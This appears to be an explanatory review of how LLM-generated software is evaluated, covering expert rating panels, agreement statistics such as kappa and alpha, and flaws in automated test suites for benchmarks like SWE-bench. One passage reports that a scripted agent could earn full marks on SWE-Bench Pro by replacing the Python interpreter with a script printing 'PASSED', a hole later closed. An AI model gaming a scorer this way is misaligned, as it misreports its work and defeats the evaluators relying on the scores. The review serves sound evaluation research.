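# Human rating and automated scoring of LLM-generated software: cost, consistency and comparability

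## Requirements, raters and automated scorers

Evaluating LLM-generated software means deciding whether a program written by a large language model (LLM) does what its description specifies. Developers do this before they rely on a program, and researchers do it thousands of times when they compare models. A person with relevant skill can judge the program by running it, reading its code, or both. An automated scorer can also judge it, and is usually faster and cheaper. Their verdicts on the same program often differ, partly because one is wrong and partly because they measure different things.

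### From a description to a program

A few years ago models mostly completed single lines and functions, but many now build whole projects. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up typical of current research. The model works as an agent, running in a loop where it can edit files, execute commands and read the output. It starts with an empty workspace, no network access and a specification, which contains all the information it gets about the task. Half of the specifications are longer than about 17,000 characters. The agent has up to four hours to write a complete project and a script that installs it. The researchers then copy the project into a clean environment, run the script and test the result. They gave 186 such tasks to thirteen models. The weakest model fully succeeded in 11.7% of its attempts and the strongest in 67.7%.

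A framework is the system that organises one or more agents to do such work. It supplies their instructions and tools and sets the order of the steps. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides frameworks into single-agent systems, where one agent does everything, and multi-agent systems, where agents with different roles share the work. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early multi-agent framework that imitates a software company. A product manager agent turns the user's request into a requirements document, an architect agent turns the document into a list of files and interfaces, and a project manager agent assigns the tasks. An engineer agent then writes and runs the code, and a quality assurance agent writes test cases. The same model can fill all of these roles, so a score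 for the finished program reflects both the model and the framework.

### Stated and unstated requirements

To judge a program in detail, a rater first breaks the specification into requirements. A requirement is one thing the software must do or be, small enough for the rater to mark as met or not met. Some requirements are explicit, while others are left unwritten because they are obvious to a competent developer. For example, a note-taking app must still have the user's notes after a restart.

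People leave many requirements unstated, and models do not always infer them. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which a good response depends on constraints that the user never mentions. The best model passed 48.3% of them. The scenarios were general assistant tasks rather than software development.

To decide how much unstated behaviour a rater may fairly expect, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, sort the behaviour of a reference solution (a program already known to be correct) into stated, implied and incidental parts. A new program must have the stated behaviour but need not copy the incidental behaviour, which only reflects choices that the reference solution's programmer happened to make. Implied behaviour is harder to judge because what a reader can infer depends on the reader's background, so Yao and colleagues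 use the models under evaluation as a sample of readers. If more than half of the models usually skip an unstated behaviour, Yao and colleagues treat the specification as at fault. Otherwise they count the omission as a fault in the program. They admit that this rule is imperfect because a model may infer an unstated requirement and still skip it, since tests give no credit for behaviour that they do not check.

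The requirements used to grade a program can go far beyond the request. In an older benchmark, *AgileCoder* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, 2024) used the prompt "Create a snake game" and graded the resulting programs on a list of 26 items. The list includes making the snake grow when it eats, which any developer would infer from the prompt, and adding visual effects to collisions, which far fewer would. A program can therefore lose marks for leaving out a feature that nobody requested.

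Ding and colleagues avoid this by allowing a test only for behaviour that the specification states or that follows from a standard convention in the field. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) instead deliberately varies the information, giving agents the same tasks with anything from a vague request to a complete requirements document. When agents received the vague request and could question a simulated user, the best overall rate was 38.2%. The benchmark includes the fuller versions because this figure alone doesn't show whether agents lacked the requirements or knew them and programmed badly.

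### How people give a verdict

A rater can give the whole program a single score. Hong and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 4, where 1 means non-functional code, 2 means code that runs but is imperfect, 3 means nearly perfect and 4 means flawless. This is quick, but readers cannot tell from the score which part failed, and "imperfect" covers everything from a misplaced button to half the program being missing.

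Marking each requirement as met or not met gives more detail. Nguyen and colleagues had developers with at least two years of Python experience do this, and scored each program by the share of requirements it met. A program that runs and meets 4 of 10 requirements scores 40%, and one that does not start scores 0%. All requirements count equally, so a snake game loses as much for lacking a restart option as for having a snake that does not keep moving.

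Raters can also compare two results side by side and choose the better one. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experts did this for 40 pairs, in random order and without knowing which system had produced which result. The results were automatically generated evaluations of agents, not whole applications. Choosing the better result is often easier than grading each one, but it doesn't show whether either is good enough to use.

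The natural way to judge a change to existing software is to accept it or send it back, as working developers already do. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, review 296 code changes written by models. When the maintainers asked for revisions, they recorded whether the main reason was that the patch failed to fix the problem, broke other code or was badly written. An accept verdict therefore covers more than whether the code does the stated task, since a maintainer can turn down code that works.

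### Three families of automated scoring

Tests are code that runs a program with chosen inputs and checks its output. Tests used for scoring are usually hidden from the developer, whether human or model, so that the developer cannot write a program just to pass them.

Heuristics are indirect measures that take little effort to apply. Zeng and colleagues list several from earlier studies, such as searching the code for "TODO" placeholders, comparing the wording of the code with that of the requirements, or checking that the program runs without crashing.

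Model judges are language models that read code, sometimes run it, and decide whether it is correct. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) explain in *Bias in the Loop* that developers and researchers use them when they lack both enough tests and enough people for a full review.

### One program, four scores

In this invented example, a user asks for a web app that tracks daily habits, and an agent builds it. The specification contains eight explicit requirements, and an expert adds two that any competent developer would infer. The app starts and runs without trouble, and the expert checks it against all ten requirements.

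| Requirement | In the specification? | Expert's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Add a habit | Stated | Met |
| Rename a habit | Stated | Met |
| Delete a habit | Stated | Met |
| Tick off a habit for today | Stated | Met |
| Show the current streak in days | Stated | Not met: a missed day does not reset it |
| Show completed days in a monthly calendar | Stated | Met |
| Export the history as a file | Stated | Not met: the button does nothing |
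| Refuse a habit without a name and show an error | Stated | Met |
| Keep the habits after a page reload | Implied | Met |
| Count two ticks on one day only once | Implied | Not met |

There are also ten hidden tests, one for each requirement. When the user leaves the name empty, the app displays "Please enter a name". The test checks for "Habit name cannot be empty", wording that is not in the specification, so the test fails. The expert sees a clear error message and marks the requirement as met.

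| Scoring rule | Score for the habit tracker |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 4 | 2 (runs but is imperfect) |
| Share of requirements met, by the expert's count | 70% |
| All-or-nothing success | 0 (fail) |
| Runs without crashing | Pass |

Each score is correct under its own rule, but each alone would give a reader a very different idea of the app. All-or-nothing success is the strictest of the four. Ding and colleagues use it because one missing critical behaviour can make a whole program useless, and because the share of tests passed depends on how finely someone split the behaviour into tests. The advantage of using the share of requirements met is that it separates this app from one that meets only two requirements.

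If the tests replace the expert, the app loses ten points for the wording of its error message, since it then passes six tests out of ten. The all-or-nothing score is zero either way because of the three real faults. If the agent repaired all three, the expert would count ten requirements out of ten, but the all-or-nothing score from the tests would still be zero because of a single phrase. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) instruct *Veritas*, a system that writes scoring programs automatically, to make each check as loose as possible while still distinguishing correct from incorrect results. Their example is to check the type of an error rather than its exact message.

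### False rejection and false acceptance

A false rejection occurs when the scorer fails software that meets the requirement, as the test for the error message does. A false acceptance occurs when the scorer passes software that does not meet the requirement, as would happen if someone took "runs without crashing" as proof that the habit tracker was finished. Some studies use the terms false negative and false positive instead, as METR does for tests that fail a change a maintainer would have accepted.

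A scorer that rarely accepts incorrect programs may still reject many correct ones, and vice versa. For example, a scorer that rejects every program never accepts an incorrect one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that test suites written by language models accepted only 4% to 44% of correct solutions, although the solutions they accepted were almost always correct. Most of the suites contained checks that required incorrect behaviour. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) points to a related cause. When coding agents have a reference program at hand while writing checks, they tend to test for what that program does instead of what the specification requires, so the checks reject other programs that the specification permits.

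False acceptance can be just as common. Yao and colleagues examined 4,487 attempts that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks. For 1,545 of them (34.4%), they produced a new test showing that the program violated a requirement of its task. Correcting for these violations lowered the success rate across all attempts from 50.6% to 33.2%.

Readers should check what such a percentage is a percentage of. The 34.4% is the share of accepted programs that were wrong. The share of wrong programs that the tests accepted is a different quantity:

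$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong programs accepted}}{\text{all wrong programs}}$$

Of the 8,862 attempts, 4,375 failed the official tests. If all of those programs were in fact wrong, adding the 1,545 wrong programs that passed gives 5,920 wrong programs, of which the tests accepted about 26%. The false rejection rate, the share of correct programs that the tests reject, cannot be calculated from this audit because it covered only passing attempts.

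Whether false acceptance or false rejection does more harm depends on the purpose of the evaluation. False acceptance is the greater risk for someone about to put a program into use. In a comparison of models, false rejection can be just as harmful, because it penalises a model for choices the requirements allowed and may penalise some models more than others.

### The same verdict and the right verdict

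A scorer is consistent if it gives the same verdict each time it scores the same program, and correct if that verdict is true. The failed test in the habit-tracker example is consistent but not correct, because it would wrongly reject the message "Please enter a name" every time.

Model judges need a separate check for consistency, called test-retest reliability, because they can answer the same question differently on different runs. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, explain that a high value proves little, since a judge that always picks the first of two answers is perfectly consistent but ignores quality. They also studied real judges, on general text tasks rather than software. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both had reliability of at least 0.95, yet each favoured one position. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge should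 have chosen the first answer about half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 percentage points away from half, and Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away.

Agreement among several scorers is also limited evidence that their scores are correct, since they may share a mistake. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that model judges whose verdicts held steady under irrelevant changes in wording or format were much less responsive to real changes in quality. They conclude that high agreement among judges is not evidence of a valid evaluation. The same caution applies to human raters and to statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond chance.

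Inconsistency is more informative, because if a scorer both accepts and rejects the same program under the same standard, one of the verdicts must be wrong. METR found a version of this among its human reviewers. Along with model-written changes, the maintainers reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted years before, without being told who or what had written each one. They accepted only about 68% of the human-written changes. They also rated around 85% of them as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, which METR takes as a sign that the last step to acceptance is partly a matter of personal judgement. A narrower question, such as whether the habits are still there after a page reload, leaves much less room for personal judgement.

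## Running an expert rating and measuring agreement between raters

An expert's rating of a program is a useful standard only if another competent person would have given a similar one. Inter-rater reliability is how much raters who independently judge the same items agree, and almost every choice in setting up a rating affects it.

Most of the evidence comes from three studies of whole generated programs. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced DevAI, a benchmark of 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements, and three people checked what three frameworks produced. Zeng and colleagues had three people check 546 requirements in 10 projects that agents built for their benchmark, E2EDevBench. In *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), people clicked through 18 generated web apps. All three teams used these human ratings to test model judges.

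### Choosing the raters

Studies have used very different people as expert raters. Zhuge and colleagues recruited three AI specialists from among their co-authors, Zeng and colleagues invited computer science graduate students, and Tran and colleagues used three outside reviewers. METR's raters maintained the software in question.

Authors understand the intended meaning of the requirements, but they have a stake in the results. Zhuge is also an author of MetaGPT, one of the three frameworks in the DevAI study, although MetaGPT came last. Graduate students can read code and have no such stake, but they may have little experience of what a paying user would tolerate. Maintainers have that experience, but they also apply their own project's standards, which may not be in the specification.

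The skill a rater needs depends on the task. A rater following written steps in a web app needs patience more than programming knowledge, while one checking that a model was trained on real data must be able to read a training script. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) limited their material in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* to Java, Python, C and C++ because their two raters knew those languages.

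A panel can also mix backgrounds, which makes it less likely that all the raters overlook the same things. In *TerraProbe* (2026), a study of LLM-assisted fixes to Terraform files (which configure cloud infrastructure), the lead author rated alongside two outside researchers, one in security and one in empirical software engineering.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) accepts a single rater only when the judgement rests on widely accepted theory and involves little conflict of values, such as tagging method names that contain abbreviations. Judging whether an application does what its user wanted rarely meets both conditions.

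### Choosing what each verdict covers

A rater can judge a whole program, one requirement or a single action in the interface. Judging the parts separately is harder when requirements depend on each other. For example, if a program cannot load its data, it is unclear whether the rater should also mark its chart-drawing code as failed.

Zhuge and colleagues report two scores for GPT-Pilot on DevAI. It met 44.8% of the requirements when each counted separately, and 29.0% when a requirement counted only if everything it depended on was also met. Counting separately gives credit for good work that depends on a broken part. It is also harder for raters, who must work out how the later code would behave if the earlier code worked.

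Zhuge and colleagues listed 125 "preferences", such as making an image visually appealing, separately from the requirements so that raters did not have to give a yes-or-no verdict on matters of taste.

Tran and colleagues had reviewers try 1,401 individual steps, such as opening a page or clicking a button, and judge each one. A step needs little interpretation, but somebody has to write it first, and the verdicts cover only what the steps test. The study did not measure security, visual design or code quality.

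### Instructions and practice

Zhuge and colleagues deliberately gave their raters little guidance, to capture the variation they would expect in ordinary use. The raters discussed basic standards, filled in a scorecard, and wrote down their criteria only afterwards. Their criteria differed. One rater ran the code where possible. Another saw no need to run it and judged from the code, the output files and the log of the agent's work. The third also ran nothing and read the requirements literally, but was lenient where they were vague.

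This design shows realistically how experts rate without guidance. But two raters may disagree because one made a mistake or because they applied different rules, and the percentages do not separate these causes.

Written rules and a practice round reduce the second kind of disagreement. Tran and colleagues gave reviewers a shared rubric and a practice question. The *TerraProbe* team wrote a codebook of definitions with examples and exclusions, and refined it on 10 pilot cases before the main round of 30. In *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a study of software repositories, two coders amended their rules after a first round. In the second round, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.61 on six of the eight categories. They used percentage agreement for the other two because nearly all the items in each had the same label.

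Rules can raise agreement without making the verdicts better. Two of the DevAI raters accepted a saved model if its file existed and was not empty. Two people can apply that rule identically and both pass a model that had learned nothing. The published agreement figure should exclude practice items, since the raters have already discussed them.

### Hiding which system made the program

A reviewer who expects one model to be better may judge its failures more leniently. Tran and colleagues therefore hid from reviewers which model had built each app and what scores other reviewers had given. Each reviewer assigned to a task judged all three apps built for it, so any strictness on the reviewer's part applied to every model.

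The DevAI raters do not appear to have been blinded to which agent they were rating. They could read each agent's files and logs, and one rater noted that GPT-Pilot often used dummy data paths. Removing the names might not have helped much, because GPT-Pilot saved an average of 273 lines of code per task and MetaGPT an average of 11, so a rater would soon have learned to tell them apart.

Hiding the material that identifies a system often removes evidence a rater needs. The DevAI raters could tell from the logs whether an agent had used real data. Tran's reviewers saw neither the code nor the browser console, so they could have passed a feature that only appeared to work.

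### Independent verdicts and disagreements

Raters should record their verdicts before they talk to each other. Agreement reached after a discussion is not evidence of reliability, because the discussion was meant to produce agreement.

Studies resolve disagreements between raters in different ways. Zhuge and colleagues had their raters argue until they reached a consensus on every requirement. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), two authors labelled the reports and a third, who had not taken part in the labelling, settled the conflicts. Someone new to the labelling has no earlier decision to defend, but may know the material less well.

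Some teams leave disagreements between raters unresolved. Tran and colleagues did this, and *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), which classifies software engineering papers, reports each pair of coders separately instead of constructing a consensus afterwards. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, supports this approach because subjective qualities of software may have no single correct answer. This works for a study of raters, but a benchmark that has to publish one score per program still needs a rule for resolving disagreements.

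### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but some of that agreement would occur even if both raters guessed. Cohen's kappa subtracts it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by luck alone, given how often each of them used each verdict. If one rater marks 60% of requirements as met and the other marks 50%, they would both say "met" by chance on 30% and both say "not met" on 20%, so $p_e$ is 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

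Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts, pooled from all raters, were shuffled among the items. For yes-or-no verdicts from two raters, alpha is very close to kappa. *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (2024) uses alpha because it accepts any number of raters, missing ratings and different kinds of scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, alpha can count a disagreement between 4 and 5 as less serious than one between 1 and 5.

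In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) explains which agreement statistic fits which rating design. Cohen's kappa is for two fixed raters who both judge every item. Fleiss' kappa is for larger panels, and the raters may change from item to item as long as the number per item stays the same. Alpha also allows that number to vary. Tran and colleagues had two of three reviewers judge each app, so a single Cohen's kappa could describe one pair of reviewers on the apps they both judged, but not the whole panel.

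There is no standard threshold for acceptable agreement. Caban suggests an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 when a score decides whether a system is deployed. The *Guidelines* advise reviewers to treat values between 0.66 and 0.8 as a limitation if the researchers followed good practice, and as a concern otherwise.

### The effect of skewed verdicts

Two panels can have the same percentage agreement but very different kappas. Suppose each panel has two raters who agree on 90 of 100 requirements, but about half the requirements are met in one case and only a few in the other.

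| | Half met | Few met |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "met" | 45 | 5 |
| Both say "not met" | 45 | 85 |
| Only the first rater says "met" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater says "met" | 5 | 5 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 |

In the second case, each rater says "not met" 90 times out of 100. They would agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ of the requirements by chance, so their agreement can exceed chance by at most 0.18. Kappa is therefore $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or about 0.44.

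Researchers often treat a low kappa despite high agreement as a defect of kappa, and sometimes it is. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, two annotators agreed 96.6% of the time on whether a bug report contained a summary, yet kappa was close to zero because nearly every report had one. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.467 for whether code repositories had an installation guide, although both raters said yes for 22 repositories and only two cases were borderline. When so few items fall into one category, one or two verdicts can change kappa substantially.

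But the low value in the worked example is also informative. When the first rater says "met", the second agrees only 5 times out of 10. The raters agree about failures, yet their ratings are close to useless for identifying which requirements succeeded, and a reader evaluating a weak framework may want to know exactly which ones did.

Some researchers also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and falls less when verdicts are skewed. In the "few met" example, AC1 is about 0.88, twice the kappa for the same 100 pairs. A reader who sees only one of these numbers cannot tell whether a high or low value is due to the raters or the formula. Reporting the four counts in the table takes hardly any more space and lets readers calculate any of these statistics.

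The number of categories also affects how often raters agree. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, two people agreed on 65.9% of papers when choosing among 22 categories and on 86.4% when choosing among three. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were much closer (0.62 and 0.68) because raters are less likely to agree by chance with 22 categories.

### The DevAI panel

The DevAI study, which established this kind of panel, had raters judge three frameworks (MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands) against 365 requirements each. All three frameworks ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with 30 minutes per task. Each rater gave 1,095 verdicts, and pairs of raters disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of them.

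The raters then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Zhuge and colleagues counted verdicts that differed from the consensus as errors. They also calculated how often a majority of the three original verdicts would have been wrong.

| Framework | Rater 38bb | Rater 231a | Rater cn9o | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 7.4% | 7.9% | 16.7% | 4.9% |
| GPT-Pilot | 9.0% | 12.6% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
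| OpenHands | 10.1% | 10.9% | 21.9% | 5.7% |

On GPT-Pilot, rater cn9o differed from the consensus on 23.77% of requirements (about 87), while the majority vote differed on 6.01% (about 22). Relying on this rater alone would have given a noticeably different picture of the framework. The same rater was furthest from the consensus on all three frameworks, which looks more like a different way of judging than occasional carelessness. Clearer instructions might have removed part of the difference.

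MetaGPT seems to have been the easiest framework to judge, in large part because it met so few of its requirements. The consensus was that it met 22.1% of them, so a rater who marked every requirement "not met" without examining the software would have disagreed with the consensus 22.1% of the time. Rater cn9o's actual judgments disagreed with it 16.7% of the time.

Zhuge and colleagues infer from these figures that individual experts are unreliable and that majority voting corrects most of their errors. They reason that if the consensus is close to the truth, the majority vote should be closer to the consensus than any single rater is, and it was. They accept that the consensus may still contain errors.

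The same three people produced both the original verdicts and the consensus. They trusted a verdict when all three had agreed from the start, so an error they all shared would count as correct. Where they had split two to one, the majority had only one person to persuade, so the majority vote would be close to the consensus even if the discussion had only worn that person down.

The published error rates allow a rough estimate of how often the outnumbered rater prevailed, assuming the consensus never overturned a unanimous verdict. Each split then adds one individual error if the majority prevailed and two if the outnumbered rater did, so the three raters' error rates add up to the share of requirements they split on plus the majority's error rate. For GPT-Pilot, the individual rates add up to 45.4% and the majority's error rate is 6.0%, which implies that the raters split on about 39.4%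 of requirements. The outnumbered rater prevailed in roughly 15% of those splits.

That shows the discussion did more than confirm the vote, but it doesn't show which side was right in the other 85%. A much stronger test would have been to have a second panel, uninvolved in the discussion, check a sample of the consensus verdicts.

The same estimate implies that two raters agreed, on average, on about 82% of MetaGPT's requirements and 74% of GPT-Pilot's. Correcting for chance removes most of this apparent difference. If each rater marked about as many requirements "met" as the consensus did, kappa was roughly 0.5 for both frameworks, well below the thresholds that Caban and the *Guidelines* propose.

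### Agreement across studies

Several studies of smaller pieces of work also report agreement between human raters. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) covers generated code snippets and program repairs, while *SWR-Bench* (2025) and *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) cover code review comments.

| Study | What each verdict covered | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
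| Zhuge and colleagues (DevAI) | One requirement of an AI project | About 70–90% |
| Zeng and colleagues (E2EDevBench) | One requirement of a software project | 78–88% |
| Tran and colleagues (Vibe Code Bench) | One interface step in a web app | 88.6–93.6% |
| *TerraProbe* | One fix, classified on four dimensions | 85.0–88.3%; kappa 0.75–0.81 |
| *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* | One generated snippet | Average kappa 0.26 |
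| *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* | One program repair | Average kappa 0.60 |
| *SWR-Bench* | Overall preference between two reviews | Kappa 0.56–0.63 |
| *CR-Bench-v2* | One review comment, with three possible labels | 48–75% |

The percentages and kappas in this table cannot be compared directly. If half of the requirements were met, the 78% to 88% agreement in E2EDevBench would correspond to a kappa of about 0.56 to 0.76.

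In the first three rows, agreement is higher when the verdicts are narrower, as one would expect if narrow questions leave less to interpret. *SWR-Bench* offers some support within a single study, where kappa was 0.71 to 0.87 for deciding whether a review had caught a particular known problem and 0.56 to 0.63 for choosing the better review overall. The comparison is not exact, because the higher range includes model-model and human-model pairs as well as pairs of people. The main disagreement in *TerraProbe* was also over a broad question, whether a fix matched what the user had intended.

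However, the first three studies differ in many ways besides the size of the unit. Tran's reviewers had a rubric and a practice question, and the DevAI raters had neither. Tran's reviewers only operated an interface, whereas the DevAI raters also read code and logs. The programs, the models that wrote them and the share of verdicts that were "met" also differed, and any of these could change an agreement percentage by several points.

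Interface steps also come in sequences. If nobody can log in, every step behind the login page fails, and two reviewers will agree on a long run of failures without making any difficult judgements. This is common, since problems with signing up, logging in or obtaining the right role made up 20.4% of the failures that Tran and colleagues classified across their benchmark. The 1,401 steps are therefore much weaker evidence than 1,401 unrelated verdicts would be. The DevAI raters, by contrast, judged each requirement separately from those it depended on.

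Small items can also be hard to agree on. Kappa averaged only 0.26 for snippets, which are far shorter than any of the applications. Agreement probably depends more on how definite the question is than on how much code it covers. Having the same people judge the same programs at several levels of detail, with the same preparation each time, would test this.

### A discussion or a larger panel

Zhuge and colleagues propose two ways to reduce rater error. Raters can discuss their verdicts, or researchers can recruit more than five raters and take a majority vote. They favour discussion because experts are expensive, although in their study it still increased the hours of work by about half.

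The case for a larger panel is arithmetical. If three raters each make an error with probability $e$, independently of one another, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

For an error rate of 15%, close to the DevAI average for GPT-Pilot, this gives about 6%. Five such raters would bring the error rate below 3%. Real raters are not independent, though. They tend to misread the same ambiguous sentence or miss the same hidden bug, and extra votes do not correct these shared errors.

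Discussion works better than voting when one rater has found a fact that the others missed. If one rater discovers that an app loses its data after a restart, four colleagues who never restarted it should not be able to outvote that rater. In a discussion, the rater can demonstrate the fault. On questions of interpretation, such as whether a rough chart counts as a chart, there is often nothing to demonstrate. The most confident or senior person may then prevail in a discussion, while a vote at least preserves the spread of opinion.

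Raters can combine the two methods by giving independent verdicts, discussing only the disagreements that depend on something they can check, and either voting on the rest or publishing them as unresolved. Publishing the original verdicts as well would let readers see how much the discussion changed the verdicts.

### How often studies report reliability

No one appears to have counted how many papers across software engineering omit a chance-corrected agreement statistic. The closest figure comes from Caban's survey of 55 papers from 2022 to 2026 on evaluating agents, of which 26 (47%) report no such statistic. Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure, so this percentage is not an estimate for the field.

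The ratings in Caban's survey show the same contrast between narrow and broad questions. Caban and three language models coded every paper. Their alpha was 0.834 on whether a paper reported any such statistic. The share of papers whose statistics they judged unsuited to the study's design ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%, depending on the rater.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) provide a much larger count from the neighbouring field of language processing in *Who Annotates in NLP?* They used a model to extract details of 2,667 human annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Papers usually said how they recruited annotators and how much material the annotators covered. They often left out training, the handling of disagreements and agreement values, especially when the annotators were evaluating a model's output. Reporting has improved over the period but remains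 uneven.

In their position paper *OLAF*, Imran and Zaman (2025) observe that some software engineering studies that use models as annotators report raw accuracy without correcting for chance, but they do not count how many do so.

Even when a study reports a figure, it may not measure agreement. Wang and colleagues had two people score 450 model responses from 1 to 5 and described the raters' agreement as high based on correlations, including a Pearson correlation of 0.80 for code generation. A correlation shows whether two raters rank responses similarly, but it ignores any constant difference in strictness. If one rater gives three programs 2, 3 and 4 and the other gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though the raters never gave the same program the same score.

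## Scoring with automated tests

Many coding benchmarks rely on automated tests because the tests are cheap to repeat and usually give the same result each time. The accuracy of the results depends on how well the tests match the specification. Researchers who checked this in two widely used benchmarks found many tests that reject correct programs and many that accept wrong ones.

### How a test suite reaches a verdict

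SWE-bench is a benchmark built from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature that the developers have since resolved. An agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The developers' fix is the reference patch, and the tests they submitted with it become hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch, so they check that the problem is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass with or without the reference patch, so they check that the rest of the software still works. A new patch resolves the task only if it passes every test in both groups. A patch that stops a crash when users enter a date but breaks the display of dates gets the same score as an empty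 patch.

Because every test must pass, one bad test is enough to reject a correct program. Suppose a suite has 38 tests, the median in the benchmark by Ding and colleagues, and each test independently has a 1% chance of wrongly failing a correct program. The program then passes with probability

$$0.99^{38} \approx 0.68$$

so the suite rejects almost a third of correct programs even though each test is right about them 99% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster in particular tasks, but long suites still need very accurate tests.

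The software that runs the tests can also misjudge a patch. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs could not handle test names followed by a second line of text. In one task, it recorded the description "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Such errors affected the test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of the benchmark, and caused 79 wrong patches to count as passing.

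Agents can interfere with the scoring too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revises SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The original version ran the tests in the environment where the agent had worked, so a scripted agent that fixed nothing could get full marks by replacing the Python interpreter with a script that printed "PASSED". The revised version copies only the patch into a clean environment and runs the tests there.

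### Software built from scratch

A patch to existing software leaves most names unchanged, so the hidden tests can usually find the functions they call. An agent that writes a program from scratch chooses its own names. If the original project's tests call `parse_config` and the agent named its version `load_settings`, the tests fail before they check any behaviour.

The simplest remedy is to give the developer the names in advance. Zeng and colleagues list three benchmarks, Commit0, DevEval and ProjectEval, that supply test cases or a code skeleton (files whose classes and functions are still empty). Researchers can then reuse the original tests even for large projects, such as those in Commit0, which average about 24,800 lines of code. Zeng and colleagues object that developers normally start from requirements alone. A skeleton also settles much of the design, so a benchmark that supplies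 one is poorly suited to evaluating a framework such as MetaGPT, in which a separate architect agent is supposed to do the design.

Another remedy is to test only behaviour that a user of the software can observe. Ding and colleagues wrote new tests for each task because a project's own tests often depend on its internal functions. They then wrote the specification and checked it against each assertion (a single check within a test). Where a test depended on a choice that the specification left open, they either stated the choice or loosened the test. The agent still has to follow the commands and public functions named in the specification, but it can organise the code behind them as it likes.

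Model reviewers then looked for mismatches that the task writers had missed. One reviewer compared the tests with the specification without seeing the original project, so it could not fill gaps in the specification from the project's code. Others examined failures from real attempts. In a final check of 744 attempts by four models, a model judge attributed at least one failure to the task in 29 attempts (3.9%). Ignoring those failures would have changed the result of 16 attempts. Ding and colleagues caution that the judge may have missed requirements spread across a long specification, so the agent may have been at fault in some of the 29.

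Zeng and colleagues instead adapted the original tests to each finished program. Their test-migration agent reads the new program and rewrites the original project's tests to match the new program's names and structure. Technical restrictions prevent this agent from changing the program. The developer agent never sees these tests and can choose its own design.

On average, programs passed 93.14% of the tests their own developer agents had written, but only 59.66% of the migrated tests. An agent that misreads a requirement will probably repeat the mistake in its test, and these agents had also been told to keep debugging until their tests passed. The migrated tests were harder to pass even though they covered less code, about 142 lines on average compared with about 156 for the agents' own tests.

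Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to defects that the agents' own tests missed. Poor migration could also explain some of it, because a test that calls the wrong function fails however good the program is. The migrated suites averaged about 25 tests, while the original projects averaged about 120, so much of the original checking may have been lost. Migration also gives each program a slightly different set of tests. Tests of external behaviour are better for comparing frameworks because the same tests can be run on every program, though someone has to write them.

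### Tests that are too strict

Overspecified tests also occur when agents modify existing software. In the SWE-bench task pylint-4551, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails immediately. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also describes tests that cover additional features. The reference patch for sympy-18199 fixed three issues, but the agent receives only one of them, so it can fix the stated problem and still fail the tests for the other two.

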